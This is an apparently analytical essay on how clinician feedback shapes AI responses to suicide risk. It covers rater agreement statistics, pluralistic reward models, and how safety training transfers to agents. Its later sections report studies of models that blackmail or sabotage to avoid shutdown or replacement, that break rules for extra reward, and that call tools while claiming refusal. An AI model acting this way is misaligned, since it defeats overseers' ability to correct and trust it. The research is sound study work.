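Each company chooses its own specialists, and OpenAI's October post doesn't explain how it selected the members of its network. The people who help shape a product may also help write its tests. OpenAI built ChatGPT Health with help from 260 physicians, and a spokesperson told Becker's (*The health system-affiliated physicians advising OpenAI*) that many of them had also worked on HealthBench. Even without any bias towards the company, physicians who overlook a problem when advising on the product will probably overlook it again when writing the test criteria.

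Using a different company's panel may not help much. Tech Policy Press' *How collaboration can enable action on AI and mental health* notes that many organisations draw on the same small pool of clinicians and affected users. Extra judges from that pool may repeat each other's mistakes.

Researchers outside the companies can look for different failures. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) found that the open model OLMo-2-32b became less likely to invite further conversation as users showed more signs of suicide risk, which the researchers consider contrary to clinical best practice. Graders using a rubric that rewards giving a crisis line could easily miss this, because an answer can give the number and still close the conversation. The result comes from one open model, though, and the researchers only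 suggest that others might behave similarly.

OpenAI's physician network covers more countries than the 40 contractors who labelled data for InstructGPT. Its clinicians have practised in 60 countries, and by June 2026 OpenAI listed more than 260 physicians, 49 languages and 26 specialties. That averages about five physicians per language, but the real distribution is probably much less even, and a language with two physicians may have no psychiatrist. OpenAI doesn't report the languages of the 1,800 answers that clinicians reviewed, so the review could have been mostly or entirely in English. People hint at suicide differently in different languages, so a clinician who knows only one of them can't write criteria for the others.

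OpenAI's separate Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, which advises on policy, is much smaller. Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* names eight original members, six of whom had university affiliations, five in the United States. ICT&health's *OpenAI establishes welfare council for ChatGPT* reports Ars Technica's criticism that the council had no suicide prevention specialist, although the parents of a teenager who died by suicide were already suing OpenAI. OpenAI did have access to crisis intervention specialists through its physician network, but not on the council that advised on its overall approach.

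### Whether a panel can block a release

OpenAI's expert council can influence details of the company's work but has no veto. In the council's announcement, *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), OpenAI wrote, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make". Members advised on which parental control features to build first, and their comments shaped the tone of the messages that parents receive when a teenager may be in distress.

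In January 2026, OpenAI's wellbeing council unanimously opposed the company's planned "adult mode" for erotic chats, warning of emotional dependence and of minors getting around the age checks. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, adds that OpenAI had already told the council it would go ahead anyway.

OpenAI shelved the feature indefinitely in March. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), drawing on the Financial Times, gives several reasons besides the advisers' concerns. Employees had doubts, the age-prediction system misclassified about one user in ten, and engineers struggled to keep illegal scenarios out of the output. Some investors thought the likely profit was too small for the risk, which The Next Web says may have been decisive. The council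 may have contributed to the decision, but its unanimous objection in January wasn't enough by itself.

Specialists who test a model before release seem to have no veto either. OpenAI launched the GPT-4o update even though some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. It has since made mental health and emotional reliance part of its safety testing before each release, as the *GPT-5 system card addendum* on GPT-5.1 confirms. Clinicians have some indirect influence because they helped produce the mental-health tests. But neither the October post nor the accompanying addendum sets a minimum score for release or describes any role for clinicians in the decision to release a model.

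## When experts disagree about the right answer

Experts can pass their judgement to a model through ratings, rubrics or example answers, but all of these work best when the experts roughly agree. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, measured agreement among three certified psychiatrists and found it was poor on everything they rated.

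### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

The researchers wrote 90 messages covering ten kinds of risk, including suicidal thoughts, self-harm, delusions and distorted body image. The messages varied in severity and in how openly the writer described the problem. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered all 90, for a total of 360 answers. The psychiatrists spent 90 minutes practising with the rubric and discussing their differences, then rated every answer without knowing which model had written it. This produced 1,080 annotations, each with ratings on eight factors from 1 (worst) to 5 (best).

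The main measure of agreement was the intraclass correlation (ICC), a measure of inter-rater reliability. It is the share of all the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the answers:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}}+\sigma^2_{\text{raters}}+\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}$$

The second term in the denominator grows when some raters are stricter than others, and the third covers all remaining variation, such as two raters ranking the same answers differently. By a common guideline, an ICC below 0.40 is poor and one of 0.75 or more is excellent.

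| Factor | ICC, one rater | ICC, average of three | Krippendorff's alpha | Mean rating, A / B / C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 | 3.82 / 3.54 / 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 | 4.33 / 3.96 / 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 | 4.32 / 3.94 / 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 | 4.28 / 3.78 / 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 | 4.19 / 3.65 / 2.94 |
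| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 | 4.42 / 3.76 / 3.69 |
| Actionability | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 | 4.20 / 3.73 / 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 | 3.94 / 3.72 / 3.54 |

Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement between ratings of the same answer, $D_o$, with the disagreement expected if someone shuffled all the ratings at random, $D_e$:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. A negative value, like the −0.203 for boundaries, means ratings of the same answer differ more than ratings picked at random.

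The psychiatrists seem to have disagreed mostly about how strictly to score boundaries, which would explain the negative alpha. Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 for boundaries, and a constant gap between raters is enough to make alpha negative. If two raters gave every answer a 4 and a third gave every answer a 2, alpha would be about −0.5, although none of them had distinguished one answer from another. This explanation is simpler than Jafari and colleagues' interpretation, which is that when one psychiatrist scored an answer high, the others scored it low. It also fits the ICC for boundaries, which is slightly above zero. That can only happen if the ratings rise and fall together a little once the constant gaps are removed.

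Differences in how harshly raters score matter a lot to a developer who wants a pass mark, but less for comparisons, because a rater who scores everything two points lower still prefers the same answers.

### Where they disagreed, and why

Jafari and colleagues looked for the most contested subjects by measuring how far, on average, each answer's three ratings were from their mean. Ratings of 4, 4 and 5 give a deviation of 0.44, and ratings of 3, 4 and 5 give 0.67. The mean deviation was 0.602 for answers about hallucinations, 0.598 for suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The researchers describe suicide and self-harm as the most contested subjects, though hallucinations scored slightly higher.

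A gap of 0.14 points between suicide and ADHD is small, and the reported p-value of 0.022 is not adjusted for the choice to compare almost the most contested subject with the least contested one. The extreme cases are more convincing, because the six answers with the most disagreement all concerned suicide or self-harm, although these subjects made up only a fifth of the set. One of the six replied to a low-severity message about suicidal thoughts, which is probably the study's closest match to the late-night message.

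In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described three different approaches:

- A asked first whether an answer could hurt someone, and generally passed answers that couldn't, even if they had little therapeutic value.
- B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, so a safe but cold answer could still be a failure.
- C stressed cultural context and how little an assistant knows about the user, and therefore wanted it to state explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional.

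A thought an answer set adequate boundaries if it didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The researchers call A's disagreement with C a conflict of values that more training could not remove, but the rubric's wording gives some reason to doubt this. A 4 requires a clear statement of the assistant's role, and a 2 covers answers with no disclaimer. C seems to have applied this wording more literally than A. A clearer rubric might have brought their scores together, even if A still thought the disclaimer unnecessary.

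Jafari and colleagues also misread C's ratings for harm. They take the high scores to mean that C saw the most danger, but on their rubric a 5 means no foreseeable harm. C rated the answers safer than the other two raters did, but weaker on empathy and boundaries. This complicates the picture of C as a consistently strict psychiatrist.

The study has other limits, several of which the researchers acknowledge. All three psychiatrists trained in the United States, the rubric was new, and they judged single answers with no further conversation. With only one psychiatrist per approach, the study can't separate the effects of an approach from a person's habits. Nobody rated the same answer twice, so it is also unclear how consistent each psychiatrist's ratings were. The interviews took place after the rating, and people can find principled reasons for scores they gave on instinct. Jafari and colleagues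 present the result as proof that such disagreement can occur and ask for replication. Other studies could plausibly find the same, since in field trials of psychiatry's main diagnostic manual, where clinicians assessed actual patients, chance-corrected agreement ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the diagnosis.

### OpenAI's 71–77%

OpenAI reports that its clinicians agreed in 71–77% of cases on whether an answer was desirable. This rate can't be compared with the three psychiatrists' pooled ICC of 0.27, though it looks much higher.

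Raw agreement includes agreement by luck. Cohen's kappa removes it:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two clinicians agree on 75% of answers. If each calls half of the answers acceptable, they would agree half the time by chance ($0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5$), and kappa is 0.5. If each calls 80% acceptable, chance agreement rises to 68% ($0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2$), and kappa is only about 0.22.

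| Raw agreement | Kappa if each accepts 50% | Kappa if each accepts 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 71% | 0.42 | 0.09 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 77% | 0.54 | 0.28 |

OpenAI calls the reliability "fair" but doesn't publish a kappa or the share of answers its clinicians accepted, so any of these values is possible.

Even a kappa wouldn't show which group agreed more. OpenAI's clinicians made one yes-or-no decision per answer, while the psychiatrists rated each answer on eight five-point scales. Two psychiatrists who gave an answer a 4 and a 5 would count as disagreeing on the scale, but both would probably call it desirable. The two groups also judged different answers, and an ICC falls when the answers are similar in quality, because there is less real difference to detect.

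### What averaging does

Suppose one expert wants the assistant to refer anyone who might be suicidal to a crisis line immediately, and another wants it to keep the person talking. Both positions are reasonable. Judd and colleagues, for example, warn that a chatbot that withdraws from the conversation may leave people feeling dismissed or abandoned. The two experts score four answers to the late-night message:

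| Answer | Expert who wants referral | Expert who wants conversation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a crisis line and ends the conversation | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Keeps talking but gives no crisis line | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Offers vague sympathy and mentions a helpline in passing | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Asks about suicide, gives a crisis line and keeps talking | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If the model sometimes produces the last answer, averaging works well, because both experts like that answer. If it produces only the first three, averaging favours vague sympathy, which neither expert would have chosen. If it produces only the first two, their average scores are equal, so the model keeps whatever balance between them it had before reinforcement learning.

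A larger panel makes the average more stable. If $\mathrm{ICC}_1$ is the reliability of one rater, the reliability of an average over $k$ raters is

$$\mathrm{ICC}_k = \frac{k\,\mathrm{ICC}_1}{1 + (k-1)\,\mathrm{ICC}_1}$$

Given the psychiatrists' pooled reliability of 0.269, ratings from nine psychiatrists would have to be averaged to reach 0.75, and ratings from 32 for boundaries. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) reports a similar gain from averaging on simulated counselling sessions in Japanese. Single experts had reliabilities of 0.20–0.26 on four of five scales, and averages reached 0.79–0.84, though these figures are rough because not every expert rated every session. Reliability on the fifth scale rose only from 0.03 to 0.30, perhaps partly because the simulated clients rarely showed the resistance the scale was meant to capture.

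If an average is reliable, another panel of the same kind would produce similar numbers, but the panel's members may still disagree. If 60% of all specialists favour referral and 40% favour conversation, a panel of ten might easily split evenly. A panel of 1,000 would usually land within three points of 60%, but the minority would be just as opposed as before. Unlike misleading feedback, this disagreement doesn't require either side to be wrong.

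Training can then turn a modest majority preference into what the assistant does almost every time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 60–40 split gives referral a lead of $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.405 points. With InstructGPT's penalty of 0.02, the best policy multiplies the odds of referral over conversation by $e^{0.405/0.02}$, which is over 600 million. The assistant would refer practically everyone, even though two in five specialists disagree.

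Part of the disagreement may be factual. Researchers could follow users to find out which of the two answers leads more people to get help, but no study could determine how much distress or loss of trust to accept in exchange for a safer response.

### Agreement on unacceptable answers

Experts who disagree about the best answer might still agree on which answers are unacceptable, and that may be enough for safety. The study of three psychiatrists provides little evidence on this because it contained few dangerous answers. The average harm ratings ranged from 3.9 to 4.8, on a scale where 5 is harmless.

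Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) ran a better test in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*. Six psychologists, counsellors and therapists rated 90 simulated conversations in which a model played a user and GPT-4o, GPT-5 or Gemini 3 replied. Three of them rated each conversation, using a detailed rubric called VERA-MH to judge whether the chatbot noticed suicide risk, asked about it, guided the user to human care, stayed supportive and respected the limits of an AI. They rated each of these five behaviours "best practice", "suboptimal but low potential for harm", "high potential for harm" or "not relevant".

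Two clinicians gave different ratings in 229 of 1,350 pairs, or 17%. Shuffled ratings would differ about 72% of the time, which gives an alpha of about 0.77. The published counts imply that when one clinician saw high potential for harm, a second agreed in between 72% and 90% of cases, compared with about 24% by chance. This is fairly good evidence that experts can agree on what is unacceptable.

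The most common disagreement, in about 63 of the 229 cases, was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm". This is partly because one serious fault decides the whole rating under the rubric. A clinician who thinks a crisis line was necessary and missing must choose "high potential for harm", while one who thinks it wasn't needed yet may see nothing wrong. The three clinicians also disagreed often about guiding users to human care, where their ratings were not unanimous 34% of the time. That issue is close to the dispute over whether to refer users or continue the conversation.

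All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company that developed VERA-MH and employs the researchers. They also trained together and received feedback between batches, so outside clinicians might agree less. The simulated users were all adults, built from only ten profiles.

Evidence from other settings is mixed. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts judging emotional support had a kappa of 0.80 on how much answers soothed the user, but 0.40 on how much they endorsed the user's position. In general medicine, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (*First, do NOHARM*, 2025) had specialists rate 4,249 possible actions in cases based on real consultations, and reported 95.5% agreement on appropriate and inappropriate actions. That figure counts ratings up to two scale points apart as agreement and isn't corrected for chance, so it probably overstates how much the experts agreed.

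### Settling disputes by written policy

One alternative to averaging is to decide the disputed question in advance and write the decision down. VERA-MH does this for the argument between psychiatrists A and C. It rates a chatbot that never mentions that it is an AI as suboptimal, with low potential for harm. It rates failing to ask about suicidal thoughts when there are signs of risk as having high potential for harm, and the seven sleep tips would get this rating.

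Bentley and colleagues therefore show that clinicians can apply a shared standard consistently, but not that they would have chosen it. The rubric also can't fully explain the higher agreement in their study, because the conversations varied much more in quality than the answers the psychiatrists rated, and greater variation tends to raise reliability.

A specific policy helps automated graders too. *VERA-MH* (2026) says narrower questions and a fixed sequence of steps helped graders reach agreement of at least 0.77 with experts. In the study by Bentley and colleagues, one grader agreed with the clinicians' consensus at 0.81, slightly above the clinicians' agreement with each other. *What Users Cannot See* points out that agreement with a combined rating can be higher because averaging removes the quirks of individual experts. The higher score therefore doesn't show that the grader is better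 than a clinician. The four graders tested also missed 15–23% of the cases that the clinicians' consensus rated as having high potential for harm.

A policy also has to specify how to handle ratings that still differ. Bentley and colleagues took the majority view. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), which also asked clinicians to rate potential harm, kept the more severe of two conflicting labels. These rules would produce different training data from the same conversations. The second lets one clinician's severe rating decide the label, which catches more dangerous answers but also penalises more good ones.

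### Keeping the disagreement

Another approach is to model each rater separately. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a reward model for rater $n$ as a weighted mixture of $K$ shared scoring functions:

$$r_n(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{n,k}\, V_k(x,y)$$

Training fits both the functions $V_k$ and each rater's weights $w_{n,k}$ to comparisons that record which rater made them. If one function happened to reward prompt referral and another rewarded continued conversation, the two experts above would have different weights. The rater models then serve as a jury. So far the method is a proof of concept, and the difficult decision becomes which jurors to choose.

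Jafari and colleagues suggest a similar but simpler method, in which experts state their clinical approach before they start rating. A crisis hotline could then give more weight to ratings from experts whose approach suits its users. Developers of a general assistant can't do this easily, since they don't know whether the next user will be in crisis.

Developers can also keep the whole distribution of labels. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets with several labels per pair of responses. Annotators clearly disagreed on 39% of pairs in one and 24% in the other, mostly over things like length, format or an ambiguous request. Ordinary reward models scored these pairs about as decisively as those the annotators agreed on.

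The researchers then trained reward models to predict how much opinions vary as well as the average opinion. They measured how often a model ranked a random contested pair as more contested than a random agreed one. Guessing would score 0.5, ordinary reward models scored 0.40–0.49, and the new ones scored 0.58–0.65. The best new models predicted individual preferences about as accurately as ordinary models, but they would still miss many contested pairs. The labellers were general annotators, and nobody has shown that the method works for disputes between clinicians.

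Comparisons alone can't determine the spread. If each answer's reward follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the two rewards are independent, the chance that someone prefers A depends only on

$$\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}$$

If a reward model gives each answer a mean and a standard deviation, doubling all of them leaves its predicted preferences between answers unchanged. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) sets the scale by adding two coarse labels of each answer's quality, and reports clear improvements over other methods. When a dataset lacks such labels, the method gets them from another reward model or an automated grader, which may have the same gaps in coverage. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) instead learns a set of reward functions whose votes on each pair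 of answers should match the split among people, without first sorting those people into groups.

A developer who has preserved the disagreement still has to decide what the assistant does with it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, distinguish three goals: presenting the range of views, following a specified view, and giving each answer as often as people in some population would. The third goal would be a strange fit for the late-night message, because chance would decide whether the writer got a crisis line. Matching the overall population can also hide large errors about the groups within it. In their example, two equally sized groups prefer an option 80% and 20% of the time, and a model that swaps the two rates still matches the overall 50%. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) notes that few papers have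 tried to match a distribution of human values.

For crisis messages, disagreement between experts is probably more useful as a warning. Jafari and colleagues recommend that it trigger more cautious behaviour or human review. Here too, someone has to define "cautious", because experts who favour referral and experts who favour conversation each consider their own answer cautious.

### Asking the people affected

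Psychiatrists have no special authority over how much intrusion a distressed person should tolerate for the sake of safety. Patients, carers, peer support workers and the wider public could also reasonably claim a say, since almost anyone might send such a message one day. Jafari and colleagues expect that including more of these groups would increase disagreement.

VERA-MH's developers did consult people other than their own clinicians, through a public comment period lasting several months. Respondents included people who had experienced suicidal thoughts. But only clinicians rated the conversations in the validation study, so it can't show whether people with that experience would judge them the same way. Wu and Bodhwani found no eligible work on presenting the range of views within a particular country or social group, which is roughly what a developer would need to consult several affected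 groups without averaging their views together.

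## What the model does in situations the feedback left out

Even when experts agree on the right answers or a written policy specifies them, the assistant will encounter situations that neither the experts nor the policy covered. Its behaviour then depends on what it learned from feedback on other situations and from its pretraining text.

### Three possible outcomes

Suppose a gym uses an assistant as an agent, meaning that the model acts through tools instead of only talking to a user. It reads the gym's email, cancels memberships and sends replies. One member asks to cancel because they haven't slept properly for weeks and can't see the point of carrying on. The developer's feedback taught the assistant to give answer A to the late-night message in a chat, but included no examples with tools. At least three things could happen:

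- The trained behaviour carries over. The assistant writes back with concern, asks about suicide, gives a crisis line and alerts a member of staff.
- A superficial version of it carries over. The assistant adds a crisis line to its standard cancellation email and closes the case.
- The assistant falls back on its pretraining prior. It offers the member two months at half price, as customer service emails often do.

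Models that behave perfectly in chats can still behave differently elsewhere, because training examples may not determine what a model learns from them. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter model on different documents, then on identical chats about cheese, with preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy's documents explained these preferences by affordability, and the other's by a fondness for American things. Afterwards, the affordability copy favoured cheaper items in areas such as art and transport, while the other copy took more pro-American positions on economics and culture.

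A model can learn a superficial lesson from examples that look fine individually. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, an informal update from Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers, describes an attempt to teach Gemini 3 Flash to ask for clarification when a question is too vague. Each example was reasonable, but the model began asking for clarification all the time, even in response to "What is 1+1?"

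### Why Claude 4 misbehaved as an agent

In 2025 Anthropic tested models from several companies in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model handling a company's email learns that an employee is having an affair and is about to shut the model down. Models sometimes blackmailed him. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models did this.

The researchers considered three explanations for this conduct: the feedback might have accidentally rewarded it, training for other abilities might have generalised badly, or the safety training might have had a gap where the model fell back on its pretraining prior. They now think the gap was largely responsible. The vast majority of Claude 4's training data on being helpful, honest and harmless was ordinary chat feedback without tool use, which had been enough for earlier models used mainly for chat.

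On this account, the model treats the prompt as the beginning of a dramatic story and continues it the way stories about AI often go. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, so the safety training seems to be partly tied to the character called Claude. The model still misbehaved quite often when the AI was called Claude.

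The team also trained a base model on 14 million tokens of fiction about an AI that follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave and why. The stories didn't focus on blackmail or similar traps, and the subsequent chat training was unchanged. Misconduct still fell significantly, which fits the idea that the model had been drawing on its expectations about fictional AIs.

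Good examples might also offset a bad habit learned from feedback, so their success doesn't prove the diagnosis. Kutasov and colleagues add that misconduct fell during further reinforcement learning, even in a version without special preparation, which they take as evidence against the other two explanations. But that run used only training tasks that target harmlessness, so it provides little evidence about whether training for skills such as coding had contributed.

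Such training can in principle cause misconduct. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on tasks where breaking a stated rule earned more reward, for example by making more requests to an outside service than the user had authorised. The reward measured completed work accurately. On one set of tasks, the share of attempts with a violation that earned more reward rose from 12.5% before training to 70.8% after. Shen built these tasks to reward violations, so the result doesn't show that Claude's training did the same. It does show that filling a gap in the feedback may not be enough if another part of training rewards the wrong thing. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would prevent that.

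### Near-copies of the test, and advice to users

Kutasov and colleagues had Claude generate tens of thousands of dilemmas like those in the test, then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did nothing wrong. The misconduct rate, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, fell only from 22% to 15%.

Choosing transcripts by their scores from Anthropic's preference model worked even worse. The team thinks this is because the preference model, like Claude, was poorly calibrated on such dilemmas. Developers can't use a reward model to fix a weakness it shares with the policy.

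The team got much better results by changing how the assistant explained itself. While generating transcripts, they gave the model temporary instructions, such as to oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans, then removed the instructions before training. The assistant avoided misconduct in both the old and new transcripts, but in the new ones it was more likely to reason openly about its ethics and values. The misconduct rate fell to about 3%.

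| Extra training data | Amount | Misconduct rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Near-copies of the test, with good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Near-copies, with good behaviour and ethical reasoning | About 29 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Ethical advice to users | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice in the last row came from ordinary chats in which a user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the assistant helped them think it through. The assistant faced no dilemma of its own and used no tools, yet 3 million tokens of these chats worked as well as 28 times as much near-copy data. The equivalent for the gym would be to train the assistant to advise a receptionist who has received the member's email.

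Most of the benefit depended on the quality of the answers. Claude drafted each scenario from part of the constitution, improved the prompt, wrote an answer, and then rewrote the answer with the relevant part of the constitution in view. When the team skipped the final rewrite, the misconduct rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. None of these steps required people to compare answers. The human judgement came from the constitution, which a model applied to cases its writers had never seen.

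### Reasons or better answers

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can work better than demonstrations alone, and that combining the two seems to work best. Their comparisons don't fully isolate the effect of reasons, because a rewritten answer may also be more careful or more consistent than the original. They acknowledge that they can't fully explain several of their results.

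In a closer test, Li and colleagues wrote three specifications (documents describing how a model should behave) based on the same five rules. The first gave only the rules, the second explained the values behind them, and the third split them into detailed subrules and was as long as the second. Both the explanations and the subrules reduced misconduct in agent dilemmas compared with the rules alone.

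Explanations worked better than subrules against one failure, in which a model reinterprets a safety rule to justify a harmful act. Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. For the newer Qwen3-32B, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%. A rule such as "give a crisis line when someone may be at risk" permits the cancellation email with a phone number at the bottom. An assistant that has also learned why the rule exists has more reason to notice that such an email isn't enough.

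### Passing the test without improving elsewhere

Training on near-copies of a test can produce a good score without much improvement in other situations. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, this training reduced misconduct on the test dilemmas but not in automated audits that covered other kinds of behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on such near-copies, had a blackmail rate near zero. In situations far from its training data, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The two models differ in other ways, but the experiments showed a similar pattern.

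Training on near-copies of a test also makes the test less useful, because a low score is then only weak evidence of how the model behaves in other situations. The model trained on ethical advice did best overall on an older version of the automated audit, even though its training resembled the agent test much less.

In a partial check at another company, Google DeepMind researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash on single exchanges in which the model gave difficult advice, then ran four safety tests that differed from this training. Two gave the model tools. In another, it played a therapist while a second model, playing a client with delusions, pressed it to agree. In the last, an auditor changed its strategy over five turns to provoke bad behaviour. Results improved on all four tests, though only slightly on some.

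The researchers also warn that a model unable to use a tool may look as if it is refusing to misuse it. Some of their models became worse at using tools because the training data contained no tool calls. Mixing in ordinary training data helped prevent this decline.

### From chat to tools

The chat-to-agent gap may depend partly on surface features of the training prompts. Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and longer, more varied system prompts to reinforcement learning tasks in which a user makes a harmful request. The user's message stayed the same, and the tools were never needed. Misconduct in the agent dilemmas then fell noticeably faster during training than it did with simple chat tasks alone.

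One plausible explanation is that the model had learned to be careful in prompts that looked like chats, and prompts with tool descriptions didn't look like chats. But the team changed the system prompts at the same time, so the result doesn't measure how much the unused tools contributed. The team calls the improvement "small but significant" in the detailed results and substantial in the introduction.

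Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, give reasons to expect transfer to fail. They argue that a model's answers about a described situation tell us little about how it would act there as an agent, and that current alignment training has the same weakness. A short description gives the model the relevant facts and a few options, but an agent has to find those facts among emails, files and unrelated chat, then choose from a wide range of actions. The argument applies well to the gym's inbox, where nobody tells the assistant that one cancellation request contains a possible suicide risk.

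The success of the advice data is evidence against a strong version of this argument, because training in words changed the model's actions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young themselves treat the question as empirical and still open.

*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports cases in which a model wrote a refusal while making a prohibited tool call. In *Mind the GAP* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted no forbidden tool call in 80% of interactions, compared with 21–33% for five other models.

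Most of Claude's lead came from avoiding tools altogether. It used none in 74% of interactions, which automatically count as safe. In the 26% where it did use tools, it avoided forbidden calls only about 23% of the time (6 of the 26 percentage points). This is no better than the other models' overall rates, although the requests that led Claude to use a tool may have been unusual. Instructions stressing safety raised Claude's overall safety rate to 95% and GPT-5.2's from 31% to 73%, so both models could act more cautiously than they did without those instructions.

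### Changing what the model falls back on

If a model falls back on its pretraining prior where feedback is missing, a developer can try to improve that prior. The usual method is to train on synthetic documents, such as articles, reports or stories that another model has written about how the assistant behaves. Kutasov and colleagues reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by using a large set of documents about Claude's constitution and many positive stories. Many of the stories simply showed an AI handling difficult conversations calmly or setting healthy boundaries.

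Li and colleagues call their version model spec midtraining. The model first studies documents that discuss its specification, then trains on example conversations that follow it. They tested this on agents that discover they may be replaced and have a chance to do harm to prevent it:

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the training | 68% | 54% |
| Example conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
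| Documents, then example conversations | 5% | 7% |

The example conversations were single exchanges without tools, so this is another case of chat training affecting agents. On Qwen3-32B, example conversations with written reasoning caught up with the documents as the number of examples grew towards 80,000, and both methods brought misconduct close to zero. Documents may therefore help most when example conversations are scarce, as they usually are for rare situations.

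Three of the researchers worked on both *Teaching Claude Why* and this study, so these findings are less independent than they look. The training order also differed from the one the team recommends. In the comments on the LessWrong version of *Model Spec Midtraining*, the team explains that the method normally comes before any chat training, but that the agent tests used models that were already assistants.

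A model can also learn to describe good values before it acts on them. Google DeepMind's early document-trained models could state the intended traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation. The researchers got no positive results from documents for many weeks, partly because the training damaged the model's other abilities. At Anthropic, Kutasov and colleagues found that even Claude Opus 4.5 answered differently when asked what Claude believes and what "you" believe, which suggests that the model doesn't fully identify with the character.

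Later training can erase the benefit of teaching a model values through documents. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, used about 3,000 documents to teach an 8-billion-parameter model compassion for animals. It scored 77% on their 26-question test, compared with 40% for a model trained on question-and-answer pairs, though the documents contained about 27 times as much relevant text as the pairs. The advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction training.

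At Anthropic, by contrast, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning. The later training may explain the difference, since Anthropic's run rewarded harmless behaviour, while Brazilek and Tidmarsh's later examples were unrelated to animals. Most of a real assistant's training involves neither crises nor ethics, so a developer would need to check that the effect lasts through all of it.

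### Whether safe behaviour is harder to generalise

The results from Anthropic and Google DeepMind support some optimism, but safe behaviour may be inherently harder to extend to new tasks than competence. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* that the right action changes more sharply from one task to the next when an agent has to be safe as well as competent. For example, an agent that only has to cancel gym memberships can treat two almost identical cancellation emails alike, but a safe agent has to respond very differently if one of them suggests that the writer may be suicidal.

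They prove a version of this for a simple control problem, in which an agent steers a system towards a goal and "safe" means coping with the worst disturbances. Let $K$ be the mapping from a task to the best way of controlling the system. Its Lipschitz constant, $\mathrm{Lip}(K)$, is the largest change in the output for each unit of change in the task. Under certain conditions,

$$\mathrm{Lip}(K_{\text{safe}}) \;\ge\; \frac{a^3}{\|A\|\,\big(2+4\|B\|^2\|R^{-1}\|\big)}\;\mathrm{Lip}(K_{\text{unsafe}})$$

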